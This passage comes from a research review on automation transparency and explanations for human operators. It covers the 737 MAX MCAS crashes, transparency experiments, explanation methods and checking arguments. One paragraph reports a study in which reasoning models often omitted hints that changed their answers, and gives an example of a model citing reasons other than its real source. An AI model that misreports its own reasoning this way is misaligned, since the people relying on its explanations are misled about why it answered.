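In 2013 Joseph Lyons, a US Air Force researcher, proposed that information should go both ways between machine and person, not only from the machine to the person. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes his scheme. In "robot-to-human" transparency, the machine shows the operator its purpose, its progress, its method of analysis and its information about the surroundings. In "robot-of-human" transparency, it shows its information about the operator,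 such as which tasks it has recorded as hers and whether it has assessed her as tired or overloaded. Chen and her colleagues later extended the SAT model in the same direction.

Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, define two-way transparency as the ability of both people and machines to get the information they need about the team, understand it and anticipate what follows. The coastguard's software might detect that the operator was busy on the radio and hold back a routine message. If she then chose Boat B, it might ask whether she had newer information about the current, and use her answer for the next recommendation. It would also need to display its assumptions about her so that she could correct them. Otherwise, if it wrongly assumed she was busy and held back an urgent message, she would have no way to find out.

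Holder and his colleagues cite Chen's observation that far fewer studies have examined how information gets from users to the machine than from the machine to users.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents are the best-known case of missing transparency. Boeing had given a 1960s airframe larger engines, which had to be mounted farther forward and higher on the wings to fit. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too far and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, partly because training pilots on a new type is expensive, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose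 down.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. In March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Nairobi. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, respectively (Larcker and Tayan, 2024, *Boeing 737 MAX*).

The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the MAX, and nothing in the cockpit showed when it was active. The crew did have a great deal of other information, as Barshi and his colleagues describe. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking. Within seconds, alerts appeared for mismatched altitude and airspeed readings on the left and right instruments, and for a difference in control pressure. The same faulty sensor on the left side caused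 all of these warnings, but the crew had to work that out for themselves. They then raised the flaps, a normal step after take-off that also armed MCAS.

Even a pilot who noticed the nose going down could not easily have told why. On the 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the electric motor pushing the nose down, in case the autopilot has failed. Boeing disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling back. The same action therefore stopped one system but not the other, and the pilots could not see which one was moving the tail. Barshi and his colleagues point out that MCAS was completely predictable to its designers but looked random from the cockpit. The captain countered it with a thumb switch more than 20 times, perhaps without being fully aware of the pattern, and did not mention this to the first officer. The aircraft dived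 into the sea soon after he handed over the controls.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe conclude that Boeing deliberately chose a design for pilots to "see through", meaning that they would not notice the automation. Early documents show that the company considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, then merged it into the indicator for an older system. Boeing asked by email for MCAS to be removed from the manual and the training material, and the regulator agreed. Meeting notes include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring more certification and training. A later article by the same researchers, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, calls the accidents "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". They do not reject the principle of seeing through, but speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required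 several sensors to agree. They want designers to test such decisions with people in realistic conditions.

The case is strong evidence against hiding a system that can fail and then need a pilot's help, but weaker evidence that one more message would have saved the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, and they still crashed. The Lion Air crew were already confused before MCAS acted, with a shaking column and several alerts. The content of the message would also have mattered. A screen that gave "nose too high" as the reason for MCAS's action would only have repeated the false reading. To see the error, the pilots would have needed the left and right sensor readings side by side, or a plain statement that pulling back would not stop the movement.

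### The argument for transparency

The general argument for transparency depends on four claims: operators misjudge a machine's advice because they cannot see its basis; a display can show them that basis; they will read the display; and what they read will differ enough between good and bad advice for them to tell the two apart. If any of these claims is false in a particular workplace, a more transparent display may not improve decisions there.

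The claim about why operators misjudge advice is only partly true. It fits a nurse who doesn't know how a beta-blocker affects the risk score. But the overworked nurse who relied on software she distrusted already knew it might be wrong, and a more detailed screen would have taken up some of the little time she had.

A display can show the reasons for a machine's advice if the machine works by steps that people can follow, as the boat software does. This is harder for a machine that has learned from millions of examples, because it may have no short list of reasons to show. MCAS illustrates a different problem, since a machine can display only the information it has, which may be wrong. An accurate account of its reasoning will reveal a mistake only if the operator can check it against something else, such as a second sensor or her own knowledge of the tide.

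Whether operators read the display, and whether this helps them separate good advice from bad, are questions for experiments.

### Experiments in which transparency helped

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended plans. When the agent was more transparent, participants accepted more of its correct plans and rejected more of its incorrect ones, so they had not simply become more inclined to agree. According to Bhaskara, response time and workload did not change. Participants found the system more usable when it showed its reasons and its uncertainty, but their trust rose only once it showed the uncertainty.

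Many later experiments had similar results. In 2024, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 of them in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and found that transparency had an overall benefit, though it varied with the task and the type of machine. The benefits to situation awareness and performance were most promising when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised its actions, and in those cases transparency did not add to workload. In some experiments, people also responded faster, for example when steering uncrewed aircraft away from hazards.

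The three reviewers and a colleague also ran an experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues), in which 34 ship's navigators interpreted the output of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the displays showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. According to Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the team designed the displays after observing and interviewing 11 navigators and holding workshops with five.

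More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic normally made the system's behaviour harder to understand, but transparency removed this effect. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning, so the researchers advise caution in time-critical work. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so a display of its reasoning had a built-in advantage. The experiment is weaker evidence of whether they would stop the ship from making a bad turn.

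Tests in nuclear control rooms are closer to real operation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped operators when it concerned the automation of individual components. Such automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. For example, if a controller keeps a leaking tank at the right level by opening a valve wider, an operator who sees only the level may miss the leak. Showing what the controller is doing exposes the leak. The benefits did not appear in a third experiment, in which the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that what works for a valve controller will work for an agent that makes and executes plans, the kind of machine the SAT model is meant for.

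### Experiments in which it did not help

Boyce and his colleagues ran one of the first tests of the SAT levels, with 45 students monitoring a simulated ground robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's status, another also saw its reasons, and a third saw its forecasts and uncertainty as well. The researchers expected situation awareness to rise with each addition, but found no significant difference between the groups. Trust increased over the session only in the group that saw status and reasons. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

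Bhaskara reviewed five studies of this kind for Australia's defence department and found that showing a machine's reasons generally improved performance, but that further detail sometimes made it worse. Showing uncertainty had particularly inconsistent effects. It raised trust and usability ratings in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, lowered usability ratings in another, and in a third removed the gain in situation awareness that reasons and forecasts had produced.

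The clearest harm from transparency appeared in an Army study of complacency. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent recommended route changes, some of them wrong. They measured complacency by how often people accepted the wrong recommendations. In the first experiment, participants had information about the current route but not about the proposed alternative, and seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent. Adding more information made the situation ambiguous, and participants became more complacent again, performed worse and calibrated their trust less well. People who could not interpret the extra detail probably let the agent decide.

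In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. This suggests that some of the benefit in the first experiment came from the information about the road in the agent's reasons, which participants in the second experiment already had. Wright and her colleagues think that giving operators more information about the task may reduce the harm from confusing displays of reasoning.

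### Twenty-four Army aviators

The most direct challenge to transparency comes from Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They tested 24 Army aviators, who had an average of about 2,600 flight hours, on a desktop simulator. The aviators had to follow a moving target with a joystick, answer radio calls, manage fuel and respond to warning lights, all at the same time. Software estimated their workload from the demands of these tasks. It could take over a task when the estimate rose too high and give one back when the estimate dropped too low. The software scored about 80% on most tasks, slightly better than a novice.

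Each aviator worked for ten minutes with each combination of two displays and two kinds of handoff. The opaque display had a row of switches showing which tasks were automated. The transparent display added a panel showing estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, and gave the aviator some control over how the software decided. In a voluntary handoff, a switch turned a different colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In a forced handoff, the software made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

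Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and reduced comprehension, while voluntary handoffs improved trust and situation awareness. They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aircraft, with transparency mainly for training or on request. Some of the averages in their report fit these conclusions better than others:

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
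|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Anticipation (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |

Comprehension was lower with the transparent display, but mostly when the handoffs were forced. When the aviators controlled the handoffs, comprehension fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

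The finding on workload is much less secure. It comes from a statistical test that combined ten measures, including questionnaires, pupil size, heart rhythm and task scores. When the researchers examined the measures separately, only multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to warning lights differed significantly between the displays. Both averages were better with the transparent display, which by the researchers' own reasoning indicates lower workload. The aviators' ratings of their workload barely differed. The researchers also write that the opaque display improved anticipation, although the average score was 0.63 with the transparent display and about 0.29 with the opaque one. Some results must be reversed in either the text or the table. Until somebody resolves this, the study is poor evidence that transparency raises workload.

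The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger. On average, they raised comprehension from about 0.64 to 0.84 and the radio score from 44 to 69. Some of the comprehension gain may come from the test itself, because one question was about which tasks had recently been automated, and people who operate the switches themselves are more likely to remember. Perception was somewhat lower, so situation awareness did not improve in every respect.

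The result for trust depends largely on where the aviators looked. Their questionnaire answers did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced handoffs. But when the software was managing the fuel, they spent about 13% of their viewing time on that task with voluntary handoffs and 26% with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. It could equally be a sign of complacency, since the software was far from perfect and the study did not test whether the aviators looked away at the right moments. The experiment does suggest that pilots work better with automation when they decide what it takes over, at least when they have time to decide.

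### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in task, expertise and display, so it is hard to tell why transparency helped in some and not in others. Expertise alone does not seem to explain the pattern. Transparency helped experienced navigators, and it helped control-room operators with one kind of automation but not another. Results with students have been mixed too.

Differences in reading load explain more. The navigators could give their full attention to the collision-avoidance system, whereas the aviators had four other things to watch. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe mention a 2009 control-room experiment in which making the automation transparent overloaded operators and distracted them from their main work. However, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that most studies have found either faster decisions with more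 transparency or no difference in speed.

One reason may be that some displays do part of the operator's work. In the boat example, the forecast arrival times save the operator from calculating them. A graph of the software's estimate of her workload wouldn't save her any work, because she doesn't need it to choose a boat. The experiments on choosing uncrewed vehicles mostly used displays that did part of the operator's work, while the transparent panel in the aviators' simulator was closer to the workload graph. The panel showed why the software was offering to take over a task, but not how well it would do that task at that moment, which the aviator would need to know to judge the offer.

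The display also has to contain information that distinguishes good advice from bad, and operators have to use it, but neither is certain. In the Army's convoy experiment, extra detail made the choice less clear. Giving reasons for advice can also make it more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency still made people more accurate overall, but some other studies have found that it made them less accurate by increasing their bias towards agreeing with the advice.

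In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues used the uncrewed-vehicle task to test whether extra information helps operators who have no recommendation to agree with. They expected it to help these operators most, but it improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, even though people without one seemed to examine the information more closely. Perhaps a recommendation gives people something definite to check, while without one they have to weigh all the information from scratch. Participants also decided faster and more accurately with recommendations than without.

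These results suggest that transparency helps most when it also informs operators about the work itself. A controller's valve position can reveal a leak, and an agent's reasons for avoiding a road can reveal a danger on it. The experiments were not designed to test this interpretation, but designers can still use it to choose what to add, by asking whether each item would ever change what the operator does. The age of the current measurement would qualify, because it could lead the coastguard operator to send the other boat.

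### Who should choose the level of detail

If the right amount of detail depends on the situation, operators could choose it as they work. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Participants again chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, with advice that was sometimes wrong. They did this with transparency fixed at a low level, fixed at a high level, and adjustable between the two.

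Given the choice, participants selected high transparency on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when the decision carried more risk. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than either fixed level did. In these two studies, high transparency made decisions faster but did not improve accuracy. When the researchers pooled the results with those of their earlier experiments on the same task, fixed high transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust.

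The lack of an effect of risk is a problem for displays that give details only on request. A serious mistake justifies more checking than a minor one, even when both decisions look equally easy. Operators who ask for details only when a case seems hard will also miss confident mistakes in cases that seem simple. Opening the details also takes a decision and some time, so a busy operator may not bother. The participants chose vehicles on a screen with no lives at stake, so professionals might respond more strongly to risk. Still, the results give little support to Vogl and colleagues' recommendation to keep transparency mainly for training and for when operators request it.

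The machine could instead adjust the level of detail automatically, showing more when the operator has attention to spare and less when she is overloaded. This requires an estimate of her workload. Vogl and colleagues based theirs on a scripted scenario whose demands they knew in advance, because they considered reliable estimates from heart rate, pupils and similar signals to be beyond current technology. A wrong estimate could remove details just when the operator was about to use them.

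For now, the designer seems best placed to decide most of what to show, by finding out which items help operators catch mistakes and keeping those always in view. Operators can open the rest when they want it. On the ward, that could mean showing the age of the last blood pressure reading beside the score and putting the full list of inputs and their weights behind a button.

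## Explanations and whether an operator can check them

The list of inputs and weights behind that button is an explanation, an account of why a machine produced a particular output. One display can provide both explanation and transparency, but they have different purposes. Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness underlies the SAT model, distinguished them at a 2019 National Academies panel. She described transparency as a permanent feature of the display that supports operators' understanding as they work. Explanation methods began with older AI programs that could list the rules behind a conclusion. Endsley thought these methods generally gave incomplete accounts that came too late to use during the work and were often both vague and overcomplicated.

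An explanation given after the event can still improve the operator's mental model for next time. For example, a nurse might learn the next morning that the software had missed a bleed because the patient was taking a beta-blocker. But she has to work out the general lesson herself. Robert Hoffman, another panellist, noted that most machine-generated explanations are local, covering a single output, and few are global accounts of how the machine works.

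A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it works. An example is a score that adds one point for a pulse above 100 and two for low blood pressure. A person can't follow a neural network with millions of numerical settings, so its developers need a separate method to explain its outputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that such a model helps people understand the machine but leaves them to compare the options themselves. A nurse could follow every step of the points score and still not know whether it suits her patient.

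### Four explanations of one alert

In another invented case, the ward software sounds an alert for a woman three days after a hip operation. It estimates a 30% risk that she will deteriorate within 12 hours, and the alert sounds at 20%. The average patient's risk is 8%. The software could explain the alert in four ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the nurse might see |
|---|---|
| Weights on the inputs | Pulse +12 points, breathing rate +9, temperature +4, blood pressure −3 |
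| Similar past cases | Four of the ten most similar patients deteriorated within 12 hours |
| Smallest change that would alter the output | No alert if her pulse were 96 instead of 112 |
| Written reasons | Fast breathing, a fast pulse and a mild fever suggest an early chest infection |

If the model adds up points, its developers can read the weights directly, but they have to estimate the weights of a more complicated model. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula only approximates the model and can be inaccurate. Other methods compare the case with a reference case, so the weights depend on the choice of reference. The woman's pulse might add 12 points compared with the average patient but only five compared with other patients who have just had surgery.

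Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, faced this problem with software that analyses recordings of sleeping patients. It isn't obvious what a "missing" brain wave should look like, so they used random noise as the reference and acknowledged that this could distort the weights for some signals. Their display showed only positive weights above a threshold, which made it simpler but hid evidence against the software's suggestion.

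The software finds similar past cases by searching its records for patients with the closest readings. Somebody has to define "closest", and the definition may not match how the model works. If the search gives heavy weight to age and the model ignores age, the ten patients reveal little about why the alert sounded, though they may still be useful evidence about the woman. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which radiologists reading chest X-rays were more accurate with explanations based on features of the image than with those based on typical examples.

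A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the output. To produce one, the software searches for the readings closest to the patient's own that would cancel the alert. There are usually several such sets of readings, and showing only one can make the pulse look like the sole cause when slower breathing would also have cancelled the alert. A counterfactual also describes how the model behaves rather than what is wrong with the patient. A drug that lowered the woman's pulse to 96 would cancel the alert without treating an infection.

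A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by producing one likely piece after another. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe what led to the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, but may still leave out something important. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the figures may differ for newer ones. The 2026 research on stated confidence found a similar gap between what models report and their internal activity.

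A doctor's note in a patient's record might mention a possible chest infection. A language model could take its answer from that note but cite the patient's breathing and fever as its reasons. A nurse reading this explanation would wrongly think the model's answer was independent of the doctor's opinion.

### The checking argument

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps someone check the answer. On this view, an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the operator detect a wrong answer with less effort than solving the case unaided.

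They illustrate this with a maze. A person has to decide whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and an AI recommends "yes". Without an explanation, she can either trust the recommendation or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws a route, she can follow it and see in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. She doesn't need to know how the AI found the route, so even an unfaithful explanation would do. But a faithful explanation can be useless for checking if it consists of several thousand numerical weights.

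The check can confirm that the maze has a route, but a line that crosses a wall does not prove that it has none. The check also depends on the question. If the person has to decide which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit does not help much. Fok and Weld predict that she would need to see the shortest route to each.

Checking can make even a poor machine useful. Suppose it is right with probability *a*, the operator alone is right with probability *h*, and she can always tell whether the machine is right. She accepts its correct answers and solves the other cases herself, so together they are right with probability

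*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but it raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

The same reasoning shows when checking saves time. If the machine is right a fraction *a* of the time, a check takes *c* minutes and solving the case takes *s* minutes, the operator spends an average of *c* + (1 − *a*)*s* minutes with the machine and *s* minutes without it. Checking is quicker when *c* is less than *a* × *s*. For a machine that is right 75% of the time and a case that takes ten minutes to solve, the check must take less than seven and a half minutes. This assumes that the check catches every mistake, which is seldom true outside maze tasks.

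### A dose warning and a deterioration score

Suppose a doctor prescribes 400 mg of a drug, and the hospital's software warns that this is twice the limit. The software explains that it calculated the limit by multiplying 5 mg per kilogram by the patient's weight of 40 kg, which gives 200 mg. The nurse can see that the patient weighs far more than 40 kg, and she finds that somebody entered his weight incorrectly. He weighs 80 kg, so the limit is 400 mg and the warning is wrong. Because the explanation showed the calculation, she did not have to look up the limit and calculate the dose herself.

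Even here, the check covers only part of the decision. If the man's kidneys are failing and he needs a lower limit, the sum will look correct when it isn't. The explanation also appears only when the software gives a warning, so it doesn't help the nurse notice a dangerous dose the software missed.

The alert about the woman with the hip operation is much harder to check. The nurse can confirm in a few seconds that the woman's pulse is 112, but pain could cause this as easily as an infection. To find out which, the nurse has to examine the wound, listen to the woman's chest and ask about the pain, as the nurse would have done without an explanation. The woman's recovery would not show that an estimate of 30% was wrong, because chance also affects the outcome.

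The weights can still help an operator catch some mistakes. Fok and Weld mention that an AI could diagnose lung cancer because of a mark on the scan outside the lung. A nurse might similarly notice that the alert depends on a mistyped temperature. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such discoveries seldom improve decisions overall. A machine can give a wrong answer for plausible reasons, in which case the explanation does not expose the error. It can also give a right answer for bad reasons, and the operator may then reject the answer or have to solve the case from the beginning.

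Better evidence about the patient may help more than a better explanation of the model. Emilie Roth, who chaired the National Academies panel, pointed to successful systems whose methods were opaque but which gave users enough context to judge a proposed solution themselves. For the woman, that context could be a graph of her breathing and pulse since the operation, marked with the times of her painkiller doses.

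An explanation seems to improve a single decision only if it makes the system's proposal easy to check, but that doesn't ensure that operators will catch mistakes. The students who used the Recommender did not reject more of its wrong proposals when the display showed its mistakes.

### How the experiments changed

In many early experiments, people who received an AI's recommendations with explanations did better than people working alone. But as Fok and Weld point out, the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it would have raised their scores.

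*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) removed this advantage by using AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from law school admission tests. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

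On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended answer. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A reader who saw highlighted praise at the start of a review could easily stop there and miss the complaint at the end.

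Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from this and other studies, covering tasks from predicting share prices to treating sepsis. They judged that the explanations let people check the answer in only five. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three the team had also done better when the AI gave a recommendation and a confidence figure without an explanation. One of the five was a maze experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people relied less on wrong advice when explanations made it easy to check.

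The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and people can disagree about how easy an explanation is to check. The five tasks, which were mostly answering questions, also had definite answers that a person could recognise. The comparison is good evidence that highlighting influential inputs rarely helps, but weaker evidence that other explanations help only because they are easy to check.

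### Eight sleep scorers

Kraft and colleagues tested explanations on professionals doing their own job. Sleep clinics record patients' brain waves, breathing and pulse overnight, and trained scorers mark every arousal, a brief disruption of sleep that helps diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Eight scorers, all with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, each marked about three hours of recordings from four patients.

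The AI suggested where arousals began. On two of the recordings its suggestions were available from the start, and on the other two they appeared only after the scorer had finished a first pass by hand. For each arrangement, one recording came with suggestions alone and the other with transparent assistance, which also showed the AI's confidence at every moment, its threshold for marking an arousal, and the signals that had contributed most to each suggestion.

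Kraft and colleagues compared the results with marks made in routine practice at the clinic that supplied the recordings. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a scorer's marks that are correct with the share of arousals the scorer finds, and runs from 0 to 1. Scorers averaged 0.42 by hand and 0.56 after seeing the AI's suggestions, while the AI alone scored 0.70. The researchers then divided each team's score by the AI's score on the same recording. By this measure, transparent assistance was about 18% better than suggestions alone overall, and about 30% better when scorers had first marked the recording by hand.

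Scoring also took longer with explanations. When scorers had assistance from the start, the median time was 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. When they first scored by hand, the two passes together took 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which required scorers to engage with the explanations.

The improvement is less certain than it appears from these percentages. Each condition used a different recording, which was the same for all scorers, so a difference between conditions could be a difference between patients. The AI did worse on the recordings with explanations, so dividing by its score favoured those conditions. Before the division, the average F1 score was 0.57 with explanations and 0.55 without. When scorers had assistance from the start, the average was lower with explanations (0.54 against 0.58).

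The choice of reference standard matters even more. The developers had trained the AI on marks from the same clinic, so scorers who followed its suggestions would come closer to that standard. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the clinic's marks and those all the scorers had made by hand. Against this consensus, the scorers averaged 0.57 both before and after seeing the AI's suggestions. With the suggestions, they found more of the arousals (84%, up from 69%), but a smaller share of their marks was correct (44%, down from 51%). The researchers concluded that the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. The consensus may favour unaided work because it came largely from the scorers' own unaided marks, but the result is still a reason not to treat closer agreement as better diagnosis.

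The checking argument helps explain the result. Agreement between the scorers was only slightly better than chance, so they had no common standard for checking a suggestion. Even if an explanation showed that the AI had responded to a change in breathing, they could not use it to determine whether the change counted as an arousal.

All eight scorers reported that the explanations helped them check the suggestions. On average, they gave the transparent AI 8.8 out of 10 for trust, compared with 8.4 for their own manual scoring. One scorer believed the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. After seeing its suggestions, this scorer had found 75 of the 76 consensus arousals, but had also made 236 marks that the consensus did not support, up from 156.

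### Evidence for and against each option

Miller thinks explaining a recommendation is the wrong starting point. He compares current decision aids to a friend who always announces an answer and then defends it. He would prefer them to resemble a friend who asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

His example is software that helps a clinician diagnose a mark on the skin. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without choosing between them. If the clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows that the mark's colour and position, some scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its uneven shape, itching and a recent change in colour count against it. The clinician can examine the other diagnoses in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes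 a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

The proposal fits how experienced people tend to decide, by recognising a likely answer and then testing it. In a study by Jenny Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with a one-sided explanation doesn't help an operator find that evidence.

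One way to calculate the evidence is with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a possible diagnosis *h* and a finding *x*, it is

log [*P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given not *h*)].

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative weight counts against it. For the man who may be bleeding after his abdominal operation, suppose that fast breathing occurs in 60% of bleeding patients and 20% of others. It then multiplies the odds of bleeding by three, a weight of about +1.1. If a steady pulse occurs in 30% of bleeding patients and 75% of others, it multiplies the odds by 0.4, a weight of about −0.9. If the two findings are independent, together they multiply the odds by only 1.2. But a nurse who knows that a beta-blocker is holding his pulse down can disregard the pulse, which leaves the odds at three times what they were before either finding. She could not make that correction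 if she were shown only a single low score.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with 302 members of the public, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, with no recommendation. A third saw only the evidence for the model's choice, without being told what that choice was.

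The model was wrong about half of the houses. People who saw its recommendation agreed with 74% of its wrong answers, compared with 53% for those who saw the evidence for every price. They rejected 18% of its correct answers, compared with 24% for the group that saw all the evidence and 41% for the third group. The group that saw all the evidence had slightly better Brier scores than the group that saw the recommendation (0.27 against 0.29, where lower is better) and took no longer.

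The evidence display might not have outperformed a recommendation if the model had been more accurate. It prevented about 21 wrong agreements per 100 wrong answers but caused about seven extra rejections per 100 correct ones. If those rates stayed the same, the display would lead to fewer correct decisions than a recommendation once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold would be lower, because someone who rejects one wrong price may choose the other wrong price. People would probably also behave differently with a more accurate model. The display also did not protect people from misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the price was high.

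*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, by Michaela Benk and Miller, found no gain in accuracy when 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. Recommendations led people to accept a theme on less evidence, while those who explored the evidence without one required about as much as people without AI. However, people without AI were already reluctant to accept a theme, so the shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias may have made some people less biased. The finding that experts were equally susceptible comes from comparing members of the public who knew more or less about the task, not from testing professionals.

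Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI requires more thought and recommends it for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also describes the benefit as depending on having time. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, which is another reason for caution about evaluative AI.

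*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared information with and without recommendations in a medical emergency. Thirty-five clinicians listened to timed reports on 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a display collected the important findings as the report went on. In others, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end, and a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The study did not fully test Miller's proposal, because the display did not set out evidence for and against each treatment.

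The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI, a statistically significant difference. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, but this difference could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance. The recommendations themselves may explain little of the improvement. Clinicians often settled on an answer while the report was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases that would later include a recommendation and 55% of the time in the cases that would not, although the displays were still identical at that point. When a correct recommendation did appear in time, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 203 decisions.

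## Time pressure and sudden transfers of control

Many of the recommendations in that experiment came too late to be used. Mastrianni and colleagues found that, in 103 of the 306 decisions due to get a correct recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next patient before it appeared. A real system would have the same difficulty in an emergency, because it would receive most of its information at the same time as the staff, or later. Software that reads X-rays, by contrast, can prepare its advice before the doctor opens the image.

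Good advice can fail just because it comes too late. The machine's calculations, the operator's reading and the action itself must all fit within the time budget, which ends at the last moment when action still helps.

### What fits into 25 seconds

Suppose the operator of an uncrewed aircraft has 25 seconds to turn it away from a helicopter, and software recommends turning left. She needs 6 seconds to take in the situation, 2 to read the advice and 5 to make the turn, 13 seconds in all. The screen also lists reasons for turning left, and she needs 5 seconds to check each one against the map. She can check two reasons and finish in 23 seconds, but checking a third would make her three seconds too late.

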